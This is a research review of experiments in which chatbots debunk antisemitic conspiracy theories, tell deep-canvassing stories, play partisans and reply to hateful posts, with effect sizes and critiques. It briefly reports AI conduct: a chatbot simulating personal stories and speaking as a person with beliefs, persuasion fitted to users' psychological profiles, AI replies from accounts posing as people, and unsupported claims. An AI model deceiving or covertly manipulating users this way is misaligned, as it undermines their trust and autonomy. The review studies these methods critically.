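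Rand's slides, *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, give examples of Claude's arguments. Claude pointed out to people who thought the Rothschild and Soros families manipulate world events that the heirs to Walmart are richer. When people thought the Holocaust was exaggerated, it cited the Nazis' own records and said that Jewish scholars had argued for lower estimates of the death toll, not inflated ones. Claude also used the weaker argument that there are too few Jews to control governments and media.

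### Debunking compared with a label

Debunking reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation did (d = 0.64), and by 9.26 points more than the label did (d = 0.46). The effect of the label alone follows by subtraction:

13.1 − 9.26 = 3.84 points

So the label's effect was a little under a third of debunking's, though this figure is rough. The other two comparisons have margins of error of just under 3 points, and a similar margin here would put the label's effect between about 1 and 7 points.

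| Comparison | Change in belief | Change in favourability, everyone | Change in favourability, 266 people who began unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debunking against unrelated conversation | −13.1 | +0.95 (not significant) | +7.33 |
| Debunking against label | −9.26 | +0.46 (not significant) | +6.07 |
| Label against unrelated conversation (by subtraction) | −3.84 | +0.49 | +1.26 |

The last row shows no sign that condemnation backfired. On average, people who read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory did not become more confident in it or colder towards Jews, though a few individuals may have. Anyone who argues that labelling a belief entrenches it has to explain why that effect appeared neither here nor in the experiments where people confronted each other about stereotypes.

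Rabb and colleagues use the label group partly to rule out the possibility that participants guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. The label would have made that hope just as obvious as the debunking did. Even if such guessing explained the label's entire effect, it would leave about 9 points of the debunking effect unexplained. The argument is good but not conclusive, because participants may feel ruder telling a chatbot that it failed to convince them, after it has patiently answered three of their messages, than ignoring a label.

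Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations that addressed their particular claims reduced belief more than a simple statement that the theory was incorrect. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values worked about as well as tailoring the information.

### Belief and warmth towards Jews

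Rabb and colleagues found no significant change in favourability towards Jews across all participants (effect size 0.04), which suggests that correcting a belief about a group doesn't necessarily make people like the group more.

Many participants had little dislike to reduce, however, since only 266 of the 1,224 (22 percent) rated Jews below 50 at the start. Among these 266, debunking raised favourability by 7.33 points compared with the unrelated conversation (d = 0.45). Rabb and colleagues describe this as a 25 percent increase, which implies that the group began at about 29 on average and would have ended in the high thirties, still unfavourable.

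If those 266 people gained 7.33 points and nobody else changed, the average for the whole sample would rise by 1.6 points, close to the smallest change the experiment could distinguish from chance. The two results are therefore compatible. The researchers had planned in advance to check whether initial favourability made a difference, which makes this subgroup's result more trustworthy than one found by trying many subgroups.

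The most antisemitic participants changed their beliefs least. The effect was smaller among the quarter who believed most strongly in the six theories taken together, and among people who rated Jews less favourably. So the people whose feelings towards Jews improved most were not the ones whose beliefs changed most.

This makes the cause of the warming harder to identify. Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories help cause prejudice, because debunking them reduced it. But if the warming depended only on belief, the people whose belief fell most should have warmed most, unless those who already liked Jews had less room to improve. Some of what Claude wrote could also have improved opinions of Jews directly. For example, it argued that George Soros's foundations have given away more than $32 billion, which is evidence against the stereotype that Jews are greedy as well as against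 a plot.

### What was left after a month

Of the 1,224 participants, 896 completed another survey 35 to 44 days later. Rabb and colleagues give two figures for how much of the change in belief lasted, 80 percent and 49 percent.

The first comes from the debunking group alone. Its average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight afterwards and 70.3 a month later. Belief was therefore down 14.9 points at first and 12.0 points after a month, so about 80 percent of the initial fall remained.

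The second figure comes from a statistical model fitted to participants from all three groups:

change after a month = constant + 0.49 × immediate change + adjustment for starting belief

If two people both start at 80 and one drops 20 points more than the other on the day, the model predicts that this person will be about 10 points lower than the other a month later. The coefficient would have been 1 if immediate changes had lasted in full and 0 if they had vanished.

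The figures differ mainly because belief in the control group also drifted down during the month, without any debunking. Part of the debunking group's 12-point fall would therefore have happened without the conversation, and the 80 percent figure includes it. As a rough check, 49 percent of the 13.1-point effect is 6.4 points, which leaves 5.6 points of the fall for drift. The 49 percent figure is the better guide to how much of the effect lasted, because the 80 percent figure reflects all of the change since the start.

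Even the lower figure does not isolate cause and effect. In their paper on the Trump and Kirk theories, Costello and colleagues explain that the coefficient covers immediate changes from any source, not only debunking. Something that affected both later ratings but not the first could also inflate it. They call such results only suggestive.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups directly avoids this problem but is less precise. After a month, belief was still significantly lower in the debunking group. Among people who had initially viewed Jews unfavourably, favourability was not significantly higher, even though the statistical model estimated that 53 percent of that effect survived. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that one conversation can weaken an antisemitic belief for a month, but not that it can make people like Jews more for that long.

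### Who took part and what the model was told to do

The participants in Rabb's experiment were members of an online panel who had agreed to take a survey. Another 241 people left before the treatment and 64 left after it began. Assuming that the dropouts had not changed their minds made little difference to the results, but this check can't account for believers who would never join such a panel or would close a chatbot as soon as it disagreed with them. Rabb and colleagues describe getting people to talk to the chatbot as a central challenge. They have put a version online, but a committed antisemite has little reason to visit a website called DebunkBot.

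The researchers also told Claude to persuade people, and gave it each participant's belief, confidence and evidence at the start. Companies don't normally instruct their chatbots this way. The results show what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to debunk. The same ability can be used to promote conspiracy theories, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates.

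The label was weaker than the condemnation a chatbot might give in conversation. It appeared as a notice after a chat about working from home, not in response to anything the participant had just typed, and it called the belief dangerous without calling the person hateful. A chatbot that answered a user's remark about Jews with "that is a hateful thing to say" could provoke more guilt or anger than the notice did. The experiment also did not test refusal.

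The ADL supported the study, and several of the study's researchers also worked on the original experiments. The research team registered its main predictions before collecting the data, which limits how much the researchers' hopes could shape the results, but independent replications would still help.

The independent results so far are mixed. Ballot's team in the Netherlands and Germany found an effect, as did Nyhan's students. But in a University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, most people's views were indistinguishable from their original ones after brief, polite and personalized rebuttals. The study also had trouble with the model making unsupported claims and behaving inconsistently. Hopkins and colleagues got a conflicting result on the same subject, so how researchers set up the model may matter a good deal.

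### Behaviour and other prejudices

These experiments measured what people reported believing and feeling. After the 2024 conversations, participants said they were more willing to unfollow people who spread conspiracy theories, but this was a stated intention, not actual behavior. In the Kirk experiment, debunking had no effect on support for political violence, but average support was only about 12 out of 100 in both the debunking and control groups, which left little to reduce. Nobody checked whether participants treated Jews differently or posted less about them.

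It is also unclear whether debunking would work on prejudices that don't involve a conspiracy, which Rabb and colleagues leave to future research. A conspiracy theory makes claims that evidence can contradict, such as who owns a bank or who carried out an attack. "Immigrants are lazy" is vaguer, and a user can accept that most immigrants have jobs and still think the ones on their street are lazy.

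Boissin and colleagues provide an indirect reason to expect smaller effects. They also tested other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, and the conversations reduced belief in these by 5 points, half as much as for conspiracy theories. Rand's slides list one encouraging result on race, that conversations with AI made Americans more likely to accept structural explanations for the racial wealth gap. This again changed what people believe about a group's circumstances, and someone could accept the explanation without feeling warmer towards the group.

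## Experiments in which AI uses stories, values and questions

Debunking weakened antisemitic beliefs but did not make the average participant feel warmer towards Jews. Stories might increase warmth more, since they reduced prejudice when human canvassers told them. Researchers have now had language models tell such stories, appeal to users' moral values or sense of shared identity, and play a member of the other side.

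Only some of these experiments measured prejudice. Others measured hostility between Democrats and Republicans or opinions on policy, and their results may not carry over to prejudice. People join a party partly because of what it stands for, so a Democrat who dislikes Republicans over gun laws is at least reacting to a position that many Republicans chose.

### Deep canvassing by a language model

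In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to one of two conversations with a language model. One was a deep-canvassing conversation about undocumented immigrants, and the other had the same structure but was about smartphones.

Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked about immigrants were less prejudiced against them (d = 0.12) and more supportive of policies that help them (d = 0.14). These effects are small, but about the same size as those of human canvassers.

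Five weeks later, around the 2024 presidential election, prejudice in the canvassed group was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. The immediate result is in standard deviations, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the effect had faded. But the later difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), whereas the experiment on antisemitic beliefs found no significant difference in warmth after a similar interval.

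Costello and colleagues also used a language model to label what happened in each conversation, and looked for what predicted a change in attitude. The best predictor was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigrants, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a story about a specific immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict change.

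This part of the study is correlational, so it can't establish that the stories caused the change in attitudes. The study randomly assigned who talked about immigration, but whether a participant heard a story at that point in the conversation depended partly on what they said. People who have never dealt with immigrants may hold weaker opinions about them and soften more easily, whatever the AI says next. Informational exchanges could have the opposite problem. A hostile participant who keeps bringing up crime probably prompts factual replies from the AI, so the most factual conversations may be with the most stubborn people.

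Suppose, with invented numbers, that prejudice drops 4 points after any friendly conversation about immigrants among people who know none, and 1 point among people with a grudge against a particular immigrant. If the AI tells stories mostly to the first group and gives facts mostly to the second, stories will look about four times as effective as facts even if the two work equally well. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as starting prejudice. Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem by randomly choosing which voters heard stories from canvassers, and the stories did make a difference. That makes the AI result more believable, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with an AI.

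Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tested whether a simpler chatbot could reduce prejudice against transgender people. The chatbot detects the topic of a person's message and replies with text the researchers wrote in advance, either information or an account of someone else's experience. The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after adjustments. But dropout rates differed between the groups, and under cautious assumptions about those who left, the true effect could be zero.

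### Arguments matched to moral values

According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong by five main concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to stress care and fairness, and conservatives often put more weight on the other three. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used the theory to tailor arguments for transgender rights. In November 2024 they had 2,877 Americans fill in a questionnaire about these concerns, then assigned 1,430 of them to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o. The rest went straight to the final questions.

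The researchers told the model to argue from the values each participant cared about most. In one example, a participant writes about transgender people, "If I was still a manager, I wouldn't hire one." The chatbot thanks them for being honest, mentions that many faith traditions teach respect for all human life, and asks how human dignity might apply to decisions at work. It doesn't rebuke the participant or answer with facts about transgender employees.

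The conversation improved all the main measures at first. A week later, none of the effects was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for dropout and participants' initial warmth.

| Outcome | Straight afterwards | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | +3.9 points | +1.7 points |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (standard deviations) | +0.23 | +0.04 |
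| Agreement with statements on transgender rights (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 |

Crabtree and colleagues found little evidence of a lasting effect. That seems right for warmth and willingness to act, but the estimated effect on agreement with transgender rights was almost the same in the second survey. It was no longer statistically significant because only 1,155 people took part in that survey, which widened the margin of error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether support for rights faded.

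Even the immediate effects are less certain than they look, because 12.2 percent of people in the chat group quit before the end, compared with 1.5 percent of the group that had no conversation. Those who quit may have been the most hostile. Under worst-case assumptions about who quit, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero.

The experiment also can't show whether matching arguments to participants' values helped, because no group heard arguments that ignored their values. The chatbot was not very good at matching either. Fairness was its strongest theme in about nine out of ten conversations. It used both of a participant's two most important values in 36 percent of conversations and neither in 16 percent. Using both was associated with about 4.8 points more warmth than using neither, but this is another correlation, and it had disappeared a week later. Even with tailoring,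 the conversation increased agreement with transgender rights less among people who cared more about purity, loyalty or authority.

The method itself also raises objections. The researchers' instructions allowed the model to simulate personal stories, and in one conversation it wrote "for those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as though it were a person with those beliefs. The chatbot also fitted its persuasion on a political question to one person's psychological profile, a clear example of what OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid.

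### Shared and separate identities

People tend to favour those they count as "us", so one way to reduce prejudice is to widen the group. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tried this on white Americans' views of immigrants from Latin America. Each participant had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which took one of four approaches:

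- In the shared-identity version, it argued that immigrants and other residents are all part of one American group.
- In the dual-identity version, it argued that immigrants can be both Latin American and American.
- In the separate-identity version, it stressed differences and possible conflicts between the groups.
- In the control version, it changed the subject to technology.

The shared-identity and dual versions both made participants less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group (d = 0.32 and 0.29). Neither made them more likely to say that immigrants are simply Americans like everyone else. Participants who had the shared-identity conversation said they were more likely to do things like sign petitions for immigrants than those who had the control conversation (d = 0.24), but the overall test across the four versions was not significant.

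At the end, participants could leave an email address for up to three organisations that help immigrants. These sign-ups are a better test of behaviour than stated intentions. Participants signed up for an average of 0.26 of the three, and no version of the conversation changed this significantly.

The separate-identity version had no significant effect on any outcome. The researchers included it to see whether AI could deepen divisions, so the result is mildly reassuring, but five rounds with a polite model is a weak test of that.

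Uneven exclusions weaken the positive results. Jeboda and colleagues asked participants afterwards what the chatbot had mostly talked about, and excluded people who answered wrongly. In the shared-identity group, 65 percent answered wrongly, so the researchers also accepted "dual identity" as a correct answer for that group. They still excluded 35 percent of it, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The analysis covers the 658 people who remained. Excluding so many more people from one group undoes part of the random assignment, since people who noticed the chatbot's message may have been more attentive or more sympathetic to it.

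### Chatbots that speak for the other party

Contact between groups can reduce prejudice, but people often avoid it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly Americans avoid members of the opposing party. Participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of thinking about their own death. On average, they found talking to a human member of that party as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with only 5.1 minutes for talking to a chatbot playing a member.

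The researchers then had Democrats talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican. Afterward, these Democrats rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In a later experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth ratings by almost 10 points, but a week later the difference was 1 point and no longer significant. When the researchers combined the follow-up results from both experiments, a small effect remained (d = 0.12).

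They also found a change in behaviour. After talking about immigration with a chatbot representing the opposing party, 67 percent of participants chose to talk to a real member of that party rather than spend three minutes thinking about death, compared with 61 percent of the control group. Participants then had to do what they had chosen.

Correcting mistaken beliefs seems to explain part of the warming. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. The chatbot was less favorable to these products than real Republicans were, but its views were still closer to theirs than the Democrats' guesses were. Its conversations differed from the ones about cats and dogs more in how much they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly they were.

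Adapting this to ethnic or religious prejudice would be difficult. Asking what Republicans think about the environment makes some sense, because a party is organised around political positions. But a chatbot playing "a typical Jew" would have to invent a spokesperson for people who share no set of opinions, and might teach the user a new stereotype. To limit this risk, *GroupEnvoy* (2026) proposes an AI agent that speaks for another group while keeping its members' perspectives in their own words.

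In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that claimed to belong to one party or the other and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. When the chatbot agreed with participants, their warmth towards the other party was 4.3 points higher if it claimed to belong to that party than if it claimed to belong to their own. A chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party but disagreed with them also narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties, mainly because participants felt colder towards their own. Participants' positions on the issue did not change, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least four weeks later.

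### A firm or receptive manner

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans. A chatbot argued against participants' strongest views on subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group discussed something unrelated to politics.

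People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the control group. Those who talked to the receptive, attentive version also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, saw more limits to their own knowledge, and were more willing to have such conversations again. This is consistent with the experiment in which attentive listening made canvassers' stories no more persuasive, because feeling warmer towards opponents is different from agreeing with an argument.

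Hruschka and Appel excluded racist, sexist and homophobic positions, arguing that reducing polarization isn't a reasonable goal when one side holds such views. Their results therefore don't show how a receptive chatbot would affect someone who says that immigrants are lazy. Acknowledging the other person's view is also riskier when that view is prejudiced. "I can see why you'd think that" is polite in a conversation about gun laws, but it could sound like agreement if the user has just said that Jews control the banks.

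Pleasant conversations are not necessarily more persuasive. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared three ways of moving people towards the middle on how many immigrants the United States should admit. Some of the 838 participants talked to GPT-4o, some talked to a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them, and some read a list of arguments. All three groups moved by about 10 percentage points, and the differences between them were not significant. Participants enjoyed the AI most, but enjoyment did not predict who changed their mind once Walter took learning and trust into account.

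Walter's experiment had no untreated group and excluded people who started at the midpoint. Some participants would probably have drifted towards the middle anyway. The experiment aimed to moderate views rather than reduce prejudice, so the chatbot tried to persuade people who wanted more immigration to want less. None of the three treatments changed how much money participants gave to someone who disagreed with them.

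### Persuading oneself

Socratic questioning is based on the idea that people find their own doubts more convincing than other people's arguments. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by having 469 Americans debate a chatbot on questions such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some argued for their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. Another 58 people wrote essays without AI.

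People who argued against their own views changed less than those who defended them, both in their opinions (d = 0.20) and in how differently they felt about the two sides (d = 0.21). This suggests that self-persuasion was not the stronger force. They probably changed less because the chatbot was giving them arguments for what they already believed. A cooperative chatbot did better than a combative one with these participants (d = 0.26). They also became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives over the next two weeks, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and had only ten essay writers for comparison.

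Developers could not use the reversed debate for prejudice, because the chatbot would have to argue for prejudiced claims, such as that Jews control the banks. The chatbot might instead help a user write the case against their own belief, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that version.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned prejudiced people to Socratic questioning by an AI. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes chatbots that use Socratic questions to teach people about faulty reasoning. Its subject was misinformation in general, and participants compared the style of two of the chatbots, such as which one asked for evidence more explicitly.

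*Just the Facts* provides some indirect evidence on the use of questions. Costello and colleagues had a language model rate the debunking AI's first message for 16 techniques, including Socratic questioning. Socratic questioning tended to occur alongside techniques for building rapport, and these had almost no association with how far belief fell. The finding is weak evidence about conversations built on questions, because the researchers never told a chatbot to rely on them and a first message comes before the user has answered any.

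Crabtree's chatbot ended most of its messages with a question, but usually one with an obvious expected answer, such as whether transgender people should be treated with the same respect and fairness as everyone else. Users could answer without examining their beliefs, so the questions were not enough to make the conversations Socratic.

### The main results compared

| Study | Outcome | What the AI did | People | Immediate effect | Later effect |
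| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues | Prejudice against undocumented immigrants | Deep canvassing | 1,108 | d = 0.12 | 2.56 points after five weeks |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth towards transgender people | Matched arguments to values | 2,877 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points after a week (not significant) |
| Jeboda and colleagues | Seeing immigrants as a separate group | Argued for a shared identity | 658 | d = 0.32 | Not measured |
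| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Party hostility (Democrats' warmth towards Republicans) | Played a Republican | 1,104 | 9.8 points | 1.0 point after a week (not significant) |
| Kim and colleagues | Party hostility (warmth towards the other party) | Played an opponent who agreed | 1,983 | 4.3 points | Not significant after a month |
| Walter | Policy opinion on immigration | Argued for the middle position | 838 | About 10 percentage points (no untreated group) | Not measured |

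The largest change in warmth comes from a study of party hostility, but it almost disappeared within a week. Deep canvassing had a much smaller effect on prejudice but is the only method in the table with a clear effect on feelings after a month. That could be because the effects of stories last longer than those of arguments, but the studies also differ in group, measure and conversation length.

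### Why facts work in some experiments and stories in others

When researchers stopped a model from using facts, its effect on conspiracy beliefs fell by about two-thirds. Conversations with more storytelling did not reduce those beliefs any further. In the deep-canvassing experiment, however, stories predicted change, while information did not.

The experiments measure different outcomes. In the conspiracy experiments, the outcome is belief in a claim, which facts can directly support or refute. A story about one immigrant proves nothing about immigrants in general, but it may make the listener care about them. This difference would also explain why debunking reduced antisemitic beliefs much more than it increased warmth. But information can change feelings too, as it seems to have done when Democrats learned what Republicans think about the environment. *Perceived Economic Contributions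 Increase Positivity toward Undocumented Immigrants* provides similar evidence from three survey experiments without AI.

Another possibility is that the beliefs differ, since dislike of immigrants may not depend on any claim that evidence could contradict. But facts are also useful outside conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite experiments by Lin and colleagues during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they couldn't use factual claims.

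The quality of the facts may also matter. The debunking models responded to the evidence each person gave, whereas Kalla and Broockman's canvassers worked through a standard list of misconceptions. The AI canvasser was set up to exchange stories, so it probably didn't make the best factual case it could. Nobody has yet compared a good story about an immigrant with a good debunking of the user's beliefs about immigrants.

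The stories were different too. In *Just the Facts*, the model that couldn't use facts told stories about how people come to believe false things, and asked participants to think about people such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. The stories were not about a member of a group the participant disliked, so their failure to change conspiracy beliefs is weak evidence against using stories to reduce prejudice.

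### An experiment that would decide between them

Researchers could recruit people who believe a conspiracy theory about immigrants, such as that politicians are bringing them in to win elections, and people who hold a vaguer stereotype, such as that immigrants are lazy. A computer would assign each person to one of five conversations of equal length. The AI would answer the person's own reasons for the belief with facts, go through a standard list of facts, tell a true story about an immigrant, combine the story with the tailored facts, or discuss something unrelated. Everyone would rate their belief and their warmth towards immigrants before the conversation, straight afterwards, and a month later in a seemingly unrelated survey.

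| If the difference comes from | The experiment should show |
| --- | --- |
| The outcome | Facts reduce belief and stories increase warmth, whichever belief people started with |
| The kind of belief | Facts work better on the conspiracy theory and stories on the stereotype, for both ratings |
| The quality of the facts | Tailored facts increase warmth about as much as the story does, and the standard list does not |

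The main obstacle is the number of people it would take. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.12, the size of the AI canvasser's, takes about 1,100 people per group. The difference between the effects of a story and of facts could easily be half as large, and detecting a difference of 0.06 takes about 4,400 per group. Measuring attitudes beforehand would reduce that by 64 percent, to about 1,600, if people's first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8. Five kinds of conversation and two kinds of belief make ten groups, so the experiment would still need 16,000 people, more than fourteen times as many as Costello and colleagues had in their deep-canvassing experiment.

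## Field trials and deradicalization casework

Most people in the AI experiments had signed up for a study, and researchers judged the chatbots mainly by what those people said afterwards. Field trials are closer to the situation of a user who makes a hostile remark to a chatbot at home, because the people in them haven't volunteered. Researchers find people who have already posted something abusive or hateful, approach them without offering money, and track what they post next.

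### A chatbot for people whose comments moderators removed

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, ran such a trial in seven Reddit communities, on subjects ranging from India to social skills. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers looked for users who had written a comment that the community's moderators removed and that a classifier rated as probably toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion.

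Foote and colleagues invited 7,393 of these users to talk to a chatbot, and 893 agreed. A computer assigned 553 of them to one of five versions of the chatbot and the other 340 to a control group that never heard from it. The researchers call the 553 cases conversations, although some people never answered the chatbot's first question. The median conversation had three messages from each side.

The chatbot first quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One version then told stories about the dangers of toxic comments, another appealed to the community's rules and norms, and a third had no set style. Many users defended what they had written. One wrote, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Some found the chatbot condescending, especially when it told stories or cited norms.

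In December 2023 the researchers changed the invitation and the opening question. The new chatbot was more casual and did not discuss the removed comment. It asked either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the user had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

| | Asked about the removed comment | Asked about online behaviour in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
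| People who accepted | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| Conversations with some reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |

The last two rows leave out people who never answered the first question. Not all users counted as reflecting expressed regret, and some said they knew they were toxic and enjoyed it. Others described loneliness, or an upbringing in which not pushing back meant losing, and several asked for advice.

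The open questions look much better, but participants were not randomly assigned to them. The two approaches were tried one after the other, with different invitations, so they probably attracted different people. Someone still furious about a removed comment might accept an invitation to talk about it but ignore a vague one about online behaviour.

By a rough calculation, if everyone who accepted had been given a chatbot and had answered it, about 24 of every 1,000 people invited would have reflected under the old approach and 31 under the new one. Hostile conversations would have dropped from about 58 to 10. The new approach may have worked mostly because angry people did not accept the invitation, and they are the people such a programme most needs to reach.

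### Why good conversations didn't change behaviour

Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it. They measured how toxic the comments were, how many the person posted, and whether moderators removed any more of them. For the later participants, they also checked whether Reddit suspended the account. No version of the chatbot significantly changed any of these outcomes.

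Among the people asked about their removed comment, average toxicity fell by about 0.09 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without one, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.15. This range rules out a large effect but not a small one, such as the AI canvasser's effect of 0.12 on prejudice against undocumented immigrants. The comparison also counts people who never answered the chatbot, which dilutes any effect on those who did.

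The researchers suggest several reasons why thoughtful conversations might leave behaviour unchanged. Users may have told the chatbot what they thought they were supposed to say, or they may have been sincere but failed to follow through. Many already knew that their comments were toxic, so a lack of awareness was not what kept them from changing.

One explanation, which Foote and colleagues find compelling, is that the people who had good conversations seldom posted toxic comments in the first place. This could hide a real effect. In an invented example, a third of users are reflective and write 6 toxic comments in every 100, while the rest write 15, so the average is 12. If the chatbot halves the reflective users' toxic comments and does nothing to the others, the average drops only to 11, a change that a trial of this size could easily miss.

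Users with a more toxic history had more hostile conversations, which fits this explanation. But the researchers' figures also imply that, in the earlier part of the trial, moderators removed at least one more comment from roughly 70 percent of the control group within a month. Some of those comments may not have been toxic, but many participants clearly had room to improve. Users who had reflective conversations also changed no more than those who didn't.

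The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. A current model would probably hold a better conversation, but that alone is unlikely to be enough. GPT-4 Turbo, from the same period, weakened belief in conspiracy theories among paid participants. Correcting a conspiracy theory can give users a new fact, such as that a building fell because of fire, but users have probably already heard that insults are unkind.

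The trial also provides little evidence about prejudice. Most comments in a random sample of those removed were ordinary insults, such as telling a stranger to "cut the bullshit", and only one was clearly aimed at people of a particular nationality. The researchers told the chatbot to discuss users' behavior, not their beliefs about any group, and they did not measure attitudes, so a user who stopped swearing and began to write politely that immigrants are lazy would have counted as a success.

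### Replies to hateful posts

Experiments on Twitter, now X, have selected people because of their hateful posts, so they are more relevant to prejudice. But the treatment is much more limited, usually one public reply from a stranger.

In 2015 a political scientist tested whether it matters who gives a rebuke. The subjects were 242 white male or anonymous users who had sent someone a racial slur for black people. Bots replied to four groups of about 50 users, reminding them that such harassment hurts real people, while a fifth group received no reply. The bots had cartoon portraits that looked either white or black, and had either about 500 followers or almost none.

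Only the white account with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. In the first week, its targets used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after adjusting for earlier use. Over a month the difference was 0.11, and after two months there was no significant effect. Among users who showed their real name or face, none of the accounts reduced use of the slur, and users rebuked by a black account with few followers used it more. That increase is based on fewer than about 20 people and could be due to chance.

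Czopp, Monteith and Mark found that rebukes worked equally well whether they came from a black or a white person, but their participants were not men who had just shouted a slur at a stranger. If men who do that respond mainly to someone from their own group whom others seem to respect, a chatbot is at a disadvantage, because it has no followers and doesn't belong to their group.

Hangartner and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of reply in an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy increased deletion of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

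Some of the same researchers then compared several kinds of empathy in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). They replied to some of 2,102 xenophobic tweets from the United States within a day of each being posted. One message asked the sender to imagine being in the targeted group, another asked them to recall being attacked online themselves, and a third relayed a group member's experience. A fourth only expressed disapproval.

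In the control group, which received no reply, 5.1 percent of senders deleted their tweet. The rate was 8.7 percent among those who received one of the three empathy messages, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Among those who received only disapproval, it was 6.6 percent, not significantly higher than in the control group. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 percent of the control group's posts and 0.3 percent of posts in both the empathy and disapproval groups, but these differences were not statistically significant.

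The tweets that received an empathy message also got about half as many likes, 0.9 on average compared with 2.0. Likes reward the sender and help a post reach other people. But deleted tweets counted as having no likes, so part of the drop comes from the deletions themselves. The difference was also no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

Of the 418 replies from senders, only 13 were apologetic, while 225 were neutral and 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account. Gennaro and colleagues found no sign that one kind of message provoked more of these attacks than another.

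### When AI writes the reply

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether replies written by a language model worked better than stock messages. In June and July 2024, they used accounts that looked like ordinary people's to reply to hateful posts on X. Some replies were generic messages written in advance, while Llama 3, an open model from Meta, wrote the others to fit each post. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned that hateful posts can damage the writer's reputation. A control group got no reply. The analysis covers 2,664 users.

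Over the next two weeks, the stock warnings significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored AI replies did not. The researchers conclude that tailored replies may even backfire.

Tailoring seemed to help in the conspiracy experiments, where the AI knew the person's reasons, but a single reply to a post can be tailored only to the post. Before the trial, Bär and colleagues also noted that people more easily recognize tailored messages as AI writing and may feel deceived. The trial's replies came from accounts posing as people, which a chatbot in its own chat window doesn't do.

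*Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) reports more favourable results from giving a model information about the community, the conversation and the user as well as the hateful message. Crowd workers judged the resulting replies better than generic ones on several measures, but they had not written the hateful posts themselves.

| Trial | Users | Significantly changed behaviour | No clear effect |
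| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebukes for a racial slur, 2015 | 242 | Rebuke from a white account with many followers | The same rebuke from other accounts |
| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 | Empathy | Humour, warnings |
| Gennaro and colleagues | 2,102 | Empathy (deletions only) | Disapproval |
| Bär and colleagues | 2,664 | Stock warnings | AI-written empathy and warnings |

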